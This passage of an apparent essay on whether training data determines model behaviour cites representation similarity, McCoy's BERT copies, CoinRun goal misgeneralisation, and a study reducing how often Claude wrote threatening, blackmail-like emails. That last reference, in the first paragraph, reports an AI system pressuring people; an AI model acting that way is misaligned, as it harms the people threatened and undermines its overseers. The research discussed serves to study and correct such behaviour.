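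The agreement between language and image networks was still low, with a best score of about 0.16 out of 1. Similar representations also don't guarantee similar behaviour. Two models may both place "blackmail" close to "threat" and far from "invoice", while only one would write a threatening email. Kutasov and colleagues changed how often Claude committed such acts with 3 million tokens of advice, a tiny amount compared with the text used in pretraining. Betker could credit the data for this result, but it means that the bulk of a dataset may not determine the behaviour its designers care about most.

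McCoy's hundred copies of BERT are harder for Betker to explain, because they were trained on identical data, yet some handled sentences with the subject and object swapped far better than others. Betker's claim was about large enough models trained for long enough, and a bigger model might vary less. But more training on the original examples need not help if the wrong rule fails on few of them. Adding swapped sentences to the training data would help, as moving the coin did in CoinRun, but someone must first notice that they are missing.
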